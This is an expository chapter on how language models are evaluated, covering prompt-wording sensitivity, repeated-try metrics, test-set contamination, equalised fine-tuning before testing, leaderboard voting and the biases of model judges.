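Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured the effect of prompt layout. They kept the instruction and the worked examples the same and varied details such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after a field name like "Passage". On each of 53 tasks, they tried ten layouts and recorded the gap in accuracy between the best and the worst. The median gap was 7.5 points, and the largest for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B was 76. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points and a largest gap of 56. The effect persisted with bigger models, more worked examples and post-training.

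A prompt layout that suited one model often did not suit another. When one of two LLaMA-2 models (13B and 70B) beat the other by at least two points in one layout, there was a 14% chance that it lost by at least two points in a different layout. Sclar and colleagues therefore advised testers to report a range of scores over several layouts.

Earlier studies of prompt sensitivity had mostly scored answers by comparing the probabilities of the valid options, a method described in the previous section. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* that such scoring methods caused much of the apparent sensitivity. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 versions of the prompt for each benchmark. Where they could, they scored the answers both by the usual automatic rules and with a model judge, a second language model that compares each written answer with the correct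 one.

When scored by option probabilities, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable, with the average correlation between prompts rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a program that recognises equivalent formulas gave scores as stable as the judge's.

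A model's average score can stay stable while many individual answers change, if about as many change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Hua and colleagues had people grade one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompts. On 27% of the questions, the model was right under some prompts and wrong under others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 48%. The reply is therefore convincing about averages and rankings, but a customer who rephrases a question may still get a different answer. It also doesn't show how much of the 76-point gap came from the scoring, since Hua and colleagues tested newer models on other tasks.

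### Measurements on newer models

Multiple-choice scores of strong models now depend little on the prompt. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight reasoning models from 2025 on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test, using three prompts: one asked for the answer, one told the model to reason as an expert instructor, and one demanded a single letter. The scores of the six larger models changed by at most 0.8 points. Most of these models scored above 96%, which left little room for change, but the two small models scored around 60% and their scores still changed by at most 1.5 points.

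Ku's results also show how easily chance differences on a short exam can look like sensitivity to wording. On a single exam of 77 questions, one of the small models scored 53% with the first prompt and 70% with the third. On the 1,037 questions, it scored 63.2% and 62.7% with those prompts.

For the same reason, an experiment on wording should repeat the original prompt unchanged. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) did this with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on video clips of people working near robots. Altered prompts produced the same answer as the original run on 82.5% to 91.7% of clips. Two repeats of the original prompt matched that run on 88.9% and 90.0% of clips, so changing the prompt made little more difference than running it again.

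*Hallucination-R1* (2026) reports an apparently larger effect on short factual questions. Among the questions in one set that GPT-5 first answered correctly, it got about 10% wrong after one rewording and about 25% wrong after at least one of five rewordings. The researchers had trained a model to write rewordings that expose weaknesses, so ordinary rephrasing would probably cause fewer errors. GPT-5 also probably got some of the first answers right by luck and would have missed those questions even if they had been repeated word for word.

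Wording can still matter a lot when a prompt sets an exact requirement. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to answer 100 simple questions in a fixed number of words, such as eight. A program counted the words, so misread answers cannot explain the results. Nine models complied 54.9% of the time when told to answer "using exactly eight words". Compliance fell to 36.7% when the number came at the end of a longer sentence, and to 33.8% with "Avoid using any number of words other than eight".

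The wording also changed the ranking. In a comparison of eleven models, Claude Opus 4.8 came first with the plain instruction and fifth with "Use no word count except eight". This change in wording reversed the order of 24.1% of the pairs of models. Few people would write that instruction, and Zhan and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched off. But putting the number at the end is quite ordinary, and it lowered the score by 18 points.

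The largest recent drops in score come from counting a problem as solved only if the model solves every version of it. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) rewrote school mathematics problems and other test items in about 20 ways each and gave them to eight fairly small open models. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the mathematics problems as originally worded, 99.2% in at least one version, and only 38.2% in every version. A model with an independent 4.5% chance of error on each of 21 versions would also solve all of them only 38% of the time, so the low figure is compatible with average accuracy above 95%. Another language model, not people, checked that the rewritten problems still had the same answers.

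Thakur and colleagues conclude that the best models' scores are the most sensitive to wording, because these models lose far more from rewording than they gain. But that imbalance arises largely because a model that starts at 93.4% can gain at most 6.6 points.

The company can avoid part of the problem by testing one prompt and then using it unchanged. It cannot control how customers write, so its test set should consist of real messages. Someone comparing models for general use has no single prompt to test and needs to try several.

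### Counting repeated tries

Two measures describe what happens when a model tries the same task k times. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one try is right. *pass^k* (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k are right. If each try is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

A model that is right 95% of the time gets at least one of four tries right 99.999% of the time, and all four right about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). The 99.999% figure matters when something can check the answers, such as a program's own tests, and the 81% figure matters when every answer goes straight to a customer.

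Real tries are often not independent. Suppose one model is right on 95% of the company's messages every time and wrong on the other 5% every time, while another has a 5% chance of error on every message. Both are 95% accurate, but pass^4 is 95% for the first and 81% for the second. The company could find the kinds of messages the first model gets wrong and send those to staff, but it could not do this with the second model because its errors can occur on any message.

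To estimate the two measures, testers run each task n times and count the c right answers. They then calculate the chance that k runs drawn from those n include at least one right answer, or only right answers:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) and pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With five right answers in six runs, pass@4 is 1, since any four runs include a right one. But pass^4 is only 5/15, or 33%, because most choices of four include the one failure.

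Repeated runs also affect the margin of error. The standard error described earlier covers chance in which messages are in the test set, and with a general model there is also chance in each run. If the model is right on message i with probability pᵢ, and the company runs each of n messages K times, the variance of the average score is

[Var(pᵢ) + mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/K] / n.

The first term reflects differences between messages, and the second reflects chance variation between runs on the same message. For a score of 90% on 1,000 messages with one run each, the standard error is 0.95 points. If the two terms are equal, four runs per message reduce it to 0.75, but getting it below 0.67 requires more messages, however many runs each one gets.

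Agents' results vary from run to run on the same task. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released from 2024 to mid-2026, running each task five times. The tasks included airline customer service, such as changing bookings and issuing refunds. They scored consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes or five failures give 1, while four successes and one failure give 0.36. Consistency was low for all 15 models, and the newest were not reliably more consistent. When the team reworded the tasks, performance generally held up somewhat better for the newest models than for older ones, though the effect varied widely between models.

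A ranking from a small test can be less certain than it looks. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) re-examined a test in which eight open models each listed the rules in at most 22 prompts. When Sarkar repeatedly redrew the set of prompts at random, the last-placed model stayed last in 99% of the draws, but the top two each kept their places in only 68%. Nobody can rerun the test to settle the order, because the provider withdrew four of the eight models within ten weeks.

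### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures repeated success on tasks that look easy. Kelly (2026) announced it on 24 November in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. In one task, the model looks at a picture of coffee mugs and counts those in front that have no steam. In another, it lists the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

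*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has an original prompt, called the seed, and three variants that require the same skill but may change the names, the picture or the correct answer. The researchers ran 18 models six times on every prompt, without tools, and another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded the answers. Their main score, family pass^4, multiplies the pass^4 values of a family's four prompts to estimate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each prompt four times.

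| Model | Right on one try | Right on all four tries at a prompt | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
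| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models are right 96% to 98% of the time on one try, but average 85.8% on the family score. Each model's family score has a margin of error of four to six points, so the ranking of models with similar scores is uncertain.

Kelly and colleagues interpret the low family scores as a failure to use an ability consistently, because nearly every model gets at least one of the 16 tries right in nearly every family. But one success on one prompt does not show that a model can solve the other three. For the top five models, requiring four right answers to the same prompt lowers the average only from 96.9% to 95.5%. Most of the drop to the family score comes from requiring success on four different prompts. A model that always repeated its answers and was right on 96.9% of prompts, with its errors scattered at random, would score about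 88% on families. GPT-6.2 Astra is nearly that consistent between runs. It gets 97.9% of prompts right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right all four times, so it mostly fails the same few prompts every time. Run-to-run variation matters more for weaker models. Averaged over all 18 models, it accounts for about half of the shortfall in family scores, and the other half comes from prompts that a model failed in all six runs.

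Visual perception errors make up 73% of the wrong answers, most often a misjudged position or direction or a wrong count. Images appear in 58% of the prompts, so a different mix of tasks would change the share of perception errors. A model judge assigned the causes, and a second model judge put the share at 72%. More reasoning helps much less with images than with text. When the researchers raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning setting from low to high, its family score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks.

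The researchers kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five earlier models failed it at least once in four tries, and they chose variants in a similar way. The error rates therefore do not estimate how often models fail on everyday questions, where they would presumably fail less. The filter also makes comparisons with those earlier models unfair, because it selected prompts they had failed. This matters less when comparing the 18 main models, because 16 of them came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts.

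The comparison with people is weaker than the exam's name suggests. Four people each tried all 315 candidate seeds once, with pen and paper but no calculator or web search, and were right 80.3% of the time. The researchers then dropped every seed that fewer than three of the four had solved, and removed others for ambiguity or wrong reference answers. Individual people scored 90.8% on the remaining 136 seeds, but the selection raised that score. The leading models beat individual people on one try.

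Nobody gave people the variants or asked them to repeat a prompt, so there is no human score to compare with 85.8%. If people had an independent 9.2% chance of error on each of 16 tries, they would get all 16 right only 21% of the time. Their real score would probably be higher, since people tend to repeat both right answers and mistakes. Different tasks were hard for people and for the models. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for the models.

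## What does a score mean when the training data are unknown?

The company's engineers know that their classifier never trained on the 1,000 held-out messages, because they split the data themselves. A general model's pretraining text covers much of the web, where many benchmarks are freely available with their answers. Most developers do not disclose what they collected, so outsiders cannot check whether their models trained on the test questions. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report that most models have no published figures on the overlap between training and test data, and that outsiders cannot measure it without the training data.

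Using a test newer than the model does not fully solve the problem, since testers often have to send the questions to the company that runs the model. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2024) mention the FOMC dataset, which came out after OpenAI had collected the training data for its GPT-3 series. Later GPT-3 versions still did notably well on it. OpenAI may have trained on the questions that the dataset's creators submitted during their early experiments.

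### Three kinds of exposure

If a test item appeared in a model's training data, the model may repeat a memorized answer. Suppose a model would score 70% on a 1,000-item benchmark without memorization, but it has memorized the answers to a random 100 items. It gets those 100 right plus 70% of the other 900, for a score of 73%.

The training data may contain a close paraphrase of a test item rather than an exact copy, such as "My card still hasn't turned up" for "I am still waiting on my card?" In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the entire post-training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for paraphrases of benchmark items. They then fine-tuned models on natural and artificial paraphrases. This also raised scores on other items of the same benchmark, but not on related benchmarks. Training on items that were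 only similar in topic did not produce this gain. At realistic rates of contamination, paraphrases could raise scores on the other items about as much as exact copies, or more.

A model can also be trained on a type of task without seeing any test item or paraphrase. Training on thousands of other four-option questions may improve its score across MMLU, the 57-subject exam, without teaching it any anatomy or law. Some developers add instructions and answers to the pretraining text, and others choose the mix of text that gives the best benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) trained a classifier to find documents similar to benchmark examples and by default kept only the highest-scoring 10% of the text.

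### Searching for the test items

A developer can search the training data for long word sequences that also occur in a test and remove the matching documents. This search misses paraphrases, and it can miss even exact copies if the file formats differ. More thorough checks also compare meaning. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for exact shared passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Such a check cannot rule out that a model's earlier training data included the test items, because it covers only the data compared.

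Outsiders have to look for traces of the test data in the model's behaviour. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) introduced a test based on the order of the items. A benchmark file often lists its items in an arbitrary order, and a model that memorised the file will assign that order a higher probability than other orders. A tester can compute the probability of all the items in their published order and in 999 random orders. Because the published order is arbitrary, it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most probable if the model never saw the file. The method worked on test sets of only 1,000 items and on models with as few as 1.4 billion parameters. An audit of four public models found little evidence of widespread contamination.

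*MEGAVERSE* (2023) reports a very different result for multilingual benchmarks, where the same test flagged every model except the base version of Google's Gemma. Some of these flags may be false alarms. XQuAD, one of the flagged datasets, asks several questions about each passage. If the file keeps those questions together, its order is not arbitrary, and even a model that was not trained on it would assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one. The test also requires the probabilities a model assigns to text, which many commercial providers do not reveal. It cannot detect training on paraphrased items or on the same items in a different order.

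Dataset release dates can also suggest whether a model saw test items during training. Li and Flanigan tested 12 models from 2020 to 2023 on 16 classification datasets. They compared each model with a baseline that always gives the most common label. The models beat this baseline far more often on datasets older than their training data than on newer ones, although the newer datasets were no harder for a model fine-tuned on each task. A date comparison can still wrongly suggest contamination, because other things also change over time. Finding a test item in the training data is much stronger evidence, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the model never saw it.

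### Freshly written twins

Recht and colleagues had checked ImageNet by building a second test set in the same way as the first. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did the same for GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. The team showed human writers three GSM8K problems of a given difficulty and asked for new ones like them. Other workers solved each new problem without seeing its answer, and the team discarded the problem if the answers differed. The new set, named GSM1k, contains the 1,205 of 2,108 problems that remained after all the checks and a final selection to match the size of GSM8K's answers.

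The comparison is fair only if the two sets are equally hard. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two models whose training data predate GSM8K scored about the same on both sets.

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Microsoft's Phi models and those of the French company Mistral did worse on GSM1k at almost every size, while the leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-4, showed little or no drop. If GSM1k were simply harder, every model's score should have dropped, as happened with ImageNet, so the uneven drops suggest that some models had been trained on GSM8K problems. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K also tended to drop more, with a rank correlation of 0.6. Small drops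 may be due to chance, however, because for a model with 70% accuracy, the difference between two tests of this size has a margin of error of about 3.6 points.

Even the models with inflated scores could do some mathematics. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them, about as many as a Llama 2 model over 25 times its size. The leading models may also have been trained on GSM8K, but be good enough at mathematics that their scores did not depend on it. Zhang, Da and colleagues lean towards this explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score did not drop, and the company is unlikely to have removed GSM8K from the training data for that model alone.

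Comparing a model's scores on a benchmark and its twin can't show whether the model has practiced that type of task. A model trained on thousands of other school mathematics problems will do better on both GSM8K and GSM1k, so its two scores will still match.

### Private tests and withdrawn benchmarks

The GSM1k team kept its problems private but promised to release them by June 2025, or earlier if three open models of different origins scored 95%. It also left some finished problems out of the test, in case the others leaked through the companies that ran the models. *Position* (2025) recommends AI competitions as the most rigorous way to deal with leakage.

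When a public benchmark has leaked, testers can only replace it. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 coding problems from public Python projects, each scored by running tests on the edited code. The research group Epoch AI rates its contamination risk as high. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites leakage into training data and flawed tests, and recommends SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks.

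OpenAI then had to examine the replacement benchmark too. Leading models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The rise does not prove leakage, since models also became much better at programming in that time.

Benchmarks with private test data do not seem to stay useful for longer than those with public data. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 benchmarks and found that nearly half separated models poorly. Whether the test data were public made no clear difference, but benchmarks curated by experts remained better at separating models. This is not evidence that private tests fail to prevent contamination, because a benchmark can also stop separating models when the models improve.

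### Practice on the test task

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, believes they are fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). One fix from his group addresses training on the test task. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt regard such training as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and ask how much it distorts comparisons between models.

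They tested 56 base models, which have had pretraining but no separate post-training, and modelled accuracy as

A = α · max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r.

Here C is pretraining compute, cₑ is the point at which accuracy starts to rise above guessing, α is the rate of that rise, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead in accuracy at equal pretraining compute. That lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

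The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the newer models' lead shrank to half a point on both tests, which is not statistically significant. Fine-tuned older models also outscored the same models without fine-tuning by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' original lead.

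Another experiment helps to separate practice from memorised answers. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag are usually run by scoring each option's wording separately, and the newer models had no significant lead in that format. When the researchers listed the options with letters, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12 and 11 points. The questions were the same in both formats, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the lead. The newer models' lead on MMLU also disappeared when the researchers stopped listing the options. For a given amount of computing, the newer models did better mostly because they were more skilled at multiple choice, not because they knew more.

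Practice also changes how sudden progress looks. Some abilities seem to appear only in models above a certain size. After 64,000 practice examples, models scored above chance on MMLU with about one-twentieth of the computing they had needed before. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found the same shift. In some cases, they could use it to predict from small models whether models trained with up to four times the computing would score above chance.

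### Equal training before the test

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) turned this adjustment into a general method in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. For each of 24 benchmarks, they fine-tuned 61 models separately on that benchmark's training data and then tested them on the benchmark. They measured agreement between two rankings by Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

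Without the extra training, the average τ between benchmarks was 0.52, so two benchmarks agreed on the order of about 76% of pairs of models. With it, τ rose to 0.76, or about 88% of pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The two mathematics benchmarks had disagreed almost as much as unrelated ones, but their τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84. Rankings by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, also matched the benchmark rankings better, with τ rising from 0.48 to 0.74.

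These averages may overstate how well the method can rank models that perform similarly. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and rankings are more likely to agree when models differ greatly in size. The method also needs a training set, which many newer benchmarks lack, and permission to fine-tune, which some commercial providers do not readily give. It is meant to show how good a model can become after adaptation, so someone who will use a model as delivered still needs to test it in that form.

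### A version for reasoning tests

Scores on reasoning tests depend heavily on the data used for fine-tuning. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. A ranking based on these scores could reflect the choice of dataset more than differences between the models.

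Their alternative, published in March 2026, needs no separate training set. It uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers that earn a reward. The model first trains on a single example with a known answer, which teaches it the format. It then writes 32 answers to each test question without seeing the correct one, and the method rewards those that match the most common result. The choice of example changed accuracy on MATH500 by less than one point. The rank correlation between GSM8K and another mathematics test rose from 0.58 to 0.91.

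Training on the test questions, even without the answers, breaks the oldest rule of the held-out method. To check for harm, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH500 and found that they scored nearly the same on both halves. The first step can also be essential. On a set of medical cases, a small model that skipped it ended up diagnosing appendicitis in 99.93% of its replies, because giving the same answer every time guarantees agreement. Majority voting is also poorly suited to writing code, where agreement between answers is a weak sign that they are right.

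The method greatly reduced the apparent benefit of reasoning training. In published scores, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B led the base model by an average of 27 points, but this lead almost vanished after the adjustment. Versions trained on the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept an advantage. The comparison is imperfect because many of the scores from before the adjustment came from other papers. Wang and Heckel also limited answers to about 3,000 tokens, which may have lowered the scores of models that reason at length.

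A small Llama base model went from 0.6% to 40.5% on MATH500 with one known answer and its own votes, so it must already have had most of the ability. The earlier experiments are more open to objection, because 600,000 mathematics problems could teach a model mathematics, and equal scores afterwards would then not show that the models were equal before.

### When practice counts as ability

Practice produces real ability if it carries over to use. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare it to altitude training, which left runners better prepared for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers did not ban such training, and athletes came to regard it as a good way to train. Similarly, a company that needs its messages sorted has no reason to mind if a model does this well because it practised on other companies' messages. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems,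 Hardt asks whether we would prefer the better student or a worse one who prepared more for the exam. The answer depends on whether the student will get further training before starting work.

A lead that disappears after equal training therefore shows that the other models could catch up with little training, but the practised model may still have had the ability. A better test of the practised model is whether it keeps its gain when the task changes. The newer models lost their lead on MMLU when the options were no longer listed, and the gains from paraphrases in the experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues did not extend to related benchmarks. In both cases the models had learned something mainly useful for one kind of test.

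Some benchmarks now build such a change into their design. *GDPevo* (2026) has 24 groups of business tasks for agents, each with five training tasks and five test tasks in the same simulated business. Each training task involves some of the business's rules, and the test tasks combine those rules in new ways. An agent that has learned the rules can succeed, but repeating a procedure from training should not be enough.

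The company could make a similar comparison between two models when one scores higher on a benchmark but loses its lead after both receive equal training. It would run both models as delivered on recent customer messages that neither developer could have seen. If the higher-scoring model also sorts these messages better, the training that raised its benchmark score also helps with the company's work.

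## How are free-form answers graded?

When the company's model only sorts messages, software can grade it by comparing each label with the correct one. This no longer works if the model also writes replies. A good reply to a customer with a late parcel might give a new delivery date, link to the tracking page or ask for the order number. Staff could write one ideal reply for each message, but another reply might be just as good and share almost no words with it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) says that word-overlap scores such as BLEU and ROUGE are ineffective for such open questions, and that a rule-based grading program is extremely hard to write.

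### Running the output

Testers can grade code by running it. If the company asks a model for a function that calculates refunds, its engineers can run it on past orders and check the amounts. Any function that returns the right amounts passes, however the model wrote it. But the tests cover only the cases someone thought of, so a function may pass them all and still refund too much on a discounted order. Tests can also fail correct code, for example because it words an error message differently. Flawed tests were one of OpenAI's reasons for dropping SWE-bench Verified.

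Mathematical proofs allow a stricter check. The model writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program verifies that every step follows from the earlier ones. The tester doesn't need a reference proof. The main remaining risk is that the model proves a formal statement that differs from the problem the tester had in mind.

### Matching a short answer by meaning

Many questions have one right answer that people can word in different ways. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) took questions from two multiple-choice benchmarks, removed the options and had models answer in their own words. A second model decided whether each answer meant the same as the correct option. Even when this second model was small, with four billion parameters, it agreed with human graders almost as well as the humans agreed with each other. The method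 suits only questions whose right answers all mean the same thing.

High agreement between a model grader and human raters can hide a one-sided error. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), the two agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes. In another 10.8%, the model rejected an answer that people accepted, often because the answer, though accurate, lacked detail. The opposite happened in only 0.9%. People therefore passed 72.0% of the answers, while the model passed only 62.1%.

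### Rubrics

For longer answers, an expert can write a *rubric*, a list of requirements for a good answer. A rubric for a refund request might require the reply to state the 30-day limit and to avoid promising money before staff have checked the order. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of grading in law, legal benchmarks have converged since 2025 on one design, in which an expert writes a rubric for each task and a model checks the answer against it. Task-specific rubrics did more than anything else to bring automatic grades closer to human ones.

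Making a rubric clearer doesn't necessarily bring models' grades closer to people's. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes a procedure for clarifying rubrics without using any human grades. The models that applied the clarified rubrics agreed more with each other, but not more with people.

Experts also disagree among themselves. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, the highest and lowest marks that reviewers gave the same solution differed by an average of 23.9 points. The grading model's marks averaged within 0.01 points of the reviewers' mean, so it was neither too strict nor too lenient overall. But for the correctness of the result, its marks correlated less closely with human marks on solutions by models (0.62), which it would normally have to grade, than on solutions by people (0.76).

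### Votes between two answers

People often find it easier to choose between two answers than to score a single answer. Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023 and now called Arena, collects such choices. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one or declares a tie.

A model's share of wins would be a poor score, since some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a rating R and assumes that

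P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Software finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. A model rated 100 points above another should beat it 64% of the time. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly. This prediction requires that a single number can describe each model's strength, that the pairings are representative, and that a chain of comparisons links all the models.

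Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined two million Arena comparisons and argued that the site favoured a few large developers. These developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing Llama 4. As with a reused test set, luck probably makes the best of many scores too high. To show this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They also simulated the gain from private testing, but the paper gives conflicting figures, about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

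Their other main complaint is that Arena's data is distributed unevenly. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 30%. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on a mixture of Arena data and other material. Raising the Arena share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

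LMArena's rebuttal, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, points out that the policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could test as many versions as the site had capacity for. The simulated gains depend on a spread of scores that the researchers chose arbitrarily. By LMArena's own analysis, choosing the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. LMArena also objects that ArenaHard uses a model to pick the winners, so its results are weak evidence about human votes. It promised some changes, including treating a published score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes if the developer tests more than ten versions at once.

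The operators have the better argument about luck. Each identical copy had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a difference of 17 points is unremarkable. A lead of 11 points corresponds to winning 51.6% of votes. But new votes correct only for luck. If the versions really differ, a developer can choose the one that Arena's visitors like best, and later votes will confirm its rating. The operators see this as a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. It benefits the company only if its customers want what those visitors want. A visitor may also vote for a confident reply without noticing that it contains an invented refund rule.

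Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major laboratory uses Arena and that its paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

### Model judges

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so testers often use a model as the judge instead. The company would give the judge a customer's message, the reply, a description of a good reply and a required format for the verdict, such as "pass" or "fail". The judge writes its verdict, often with reasons, and software extracts the verdict from the text. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys a newer type of judge that works through explicit checks before reaching a verdict.

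A judge can score each answer separately or pick the better of two. Comparing every pair takes many judgments when there are many models, since 30 models form 435 pairs. Scoring answers separately takes fewer judgments, but the scores may miss small differences and can shift when the tester changes the judge.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) measured three biases by comparing twelve judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The first is *position bias*. When the researchers swapped the two answers, the judges kept their verdict only 64.8% of the time on average. In 15.0% of comparisons they chose whichever answer was shown first both times, and in 4.2% whichever was shown second. Claude Sonnet 4 kept 87.4% of its verdicts, while the small Qwen2.5-7B kept only 31.1%. Testers can run every comparison in both orders and count a changed verdict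 as a tie.

The judges also favoured long answers more than people did, choosing the longer one in 64.9% of comparisons, while people chose it in 60.2%. For overall quality, the gap was 9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other and almost zero when the lengths were similar. Longer answers also differ in content, so length may not be the whole cause.

The third bias is *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour its own output or that of related models. It is hard to measure, because a model that ranks its own answer first may simply have written the best one. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, solved this by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who wrote them. For each answer,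 the researchers calculated

D = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model.

D averaged 1.22, so models placed their own answers more than one position higher than the other judges did. All eight models showed the bias, from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A simple count of wins would have been misleading because a model that favors its own answer may also have written the best one. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges also put it first, and its D was only 0.97. Removing the grading criteria did not reduce the bias, and naming each answer's author reduced it only slightly. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so it is not yet clear which judges were closest to the truth.

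Writing style is a likely cause of self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models judged selections from a shared list of story constraints, which carry no writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made each selection, but they gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own, even when the label was false. Labels had almost the opposite effect in the medical experiment, so hiding who wrote each answer is sensible but may not help much.

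Using several judges does not remove errors they share. In the experiment by Mikhailov and colleagues, the five best judges all agreed with each other and disagreed with the human annotator in 8.9% of comparisons, and their majority vote was no more accurate than the best single judge. Reading a judge's explanations also does little to reveal its errors. People who read the explanations for verdicts that annotators had disagreed with found that 87% clearly supported the judge's choice.

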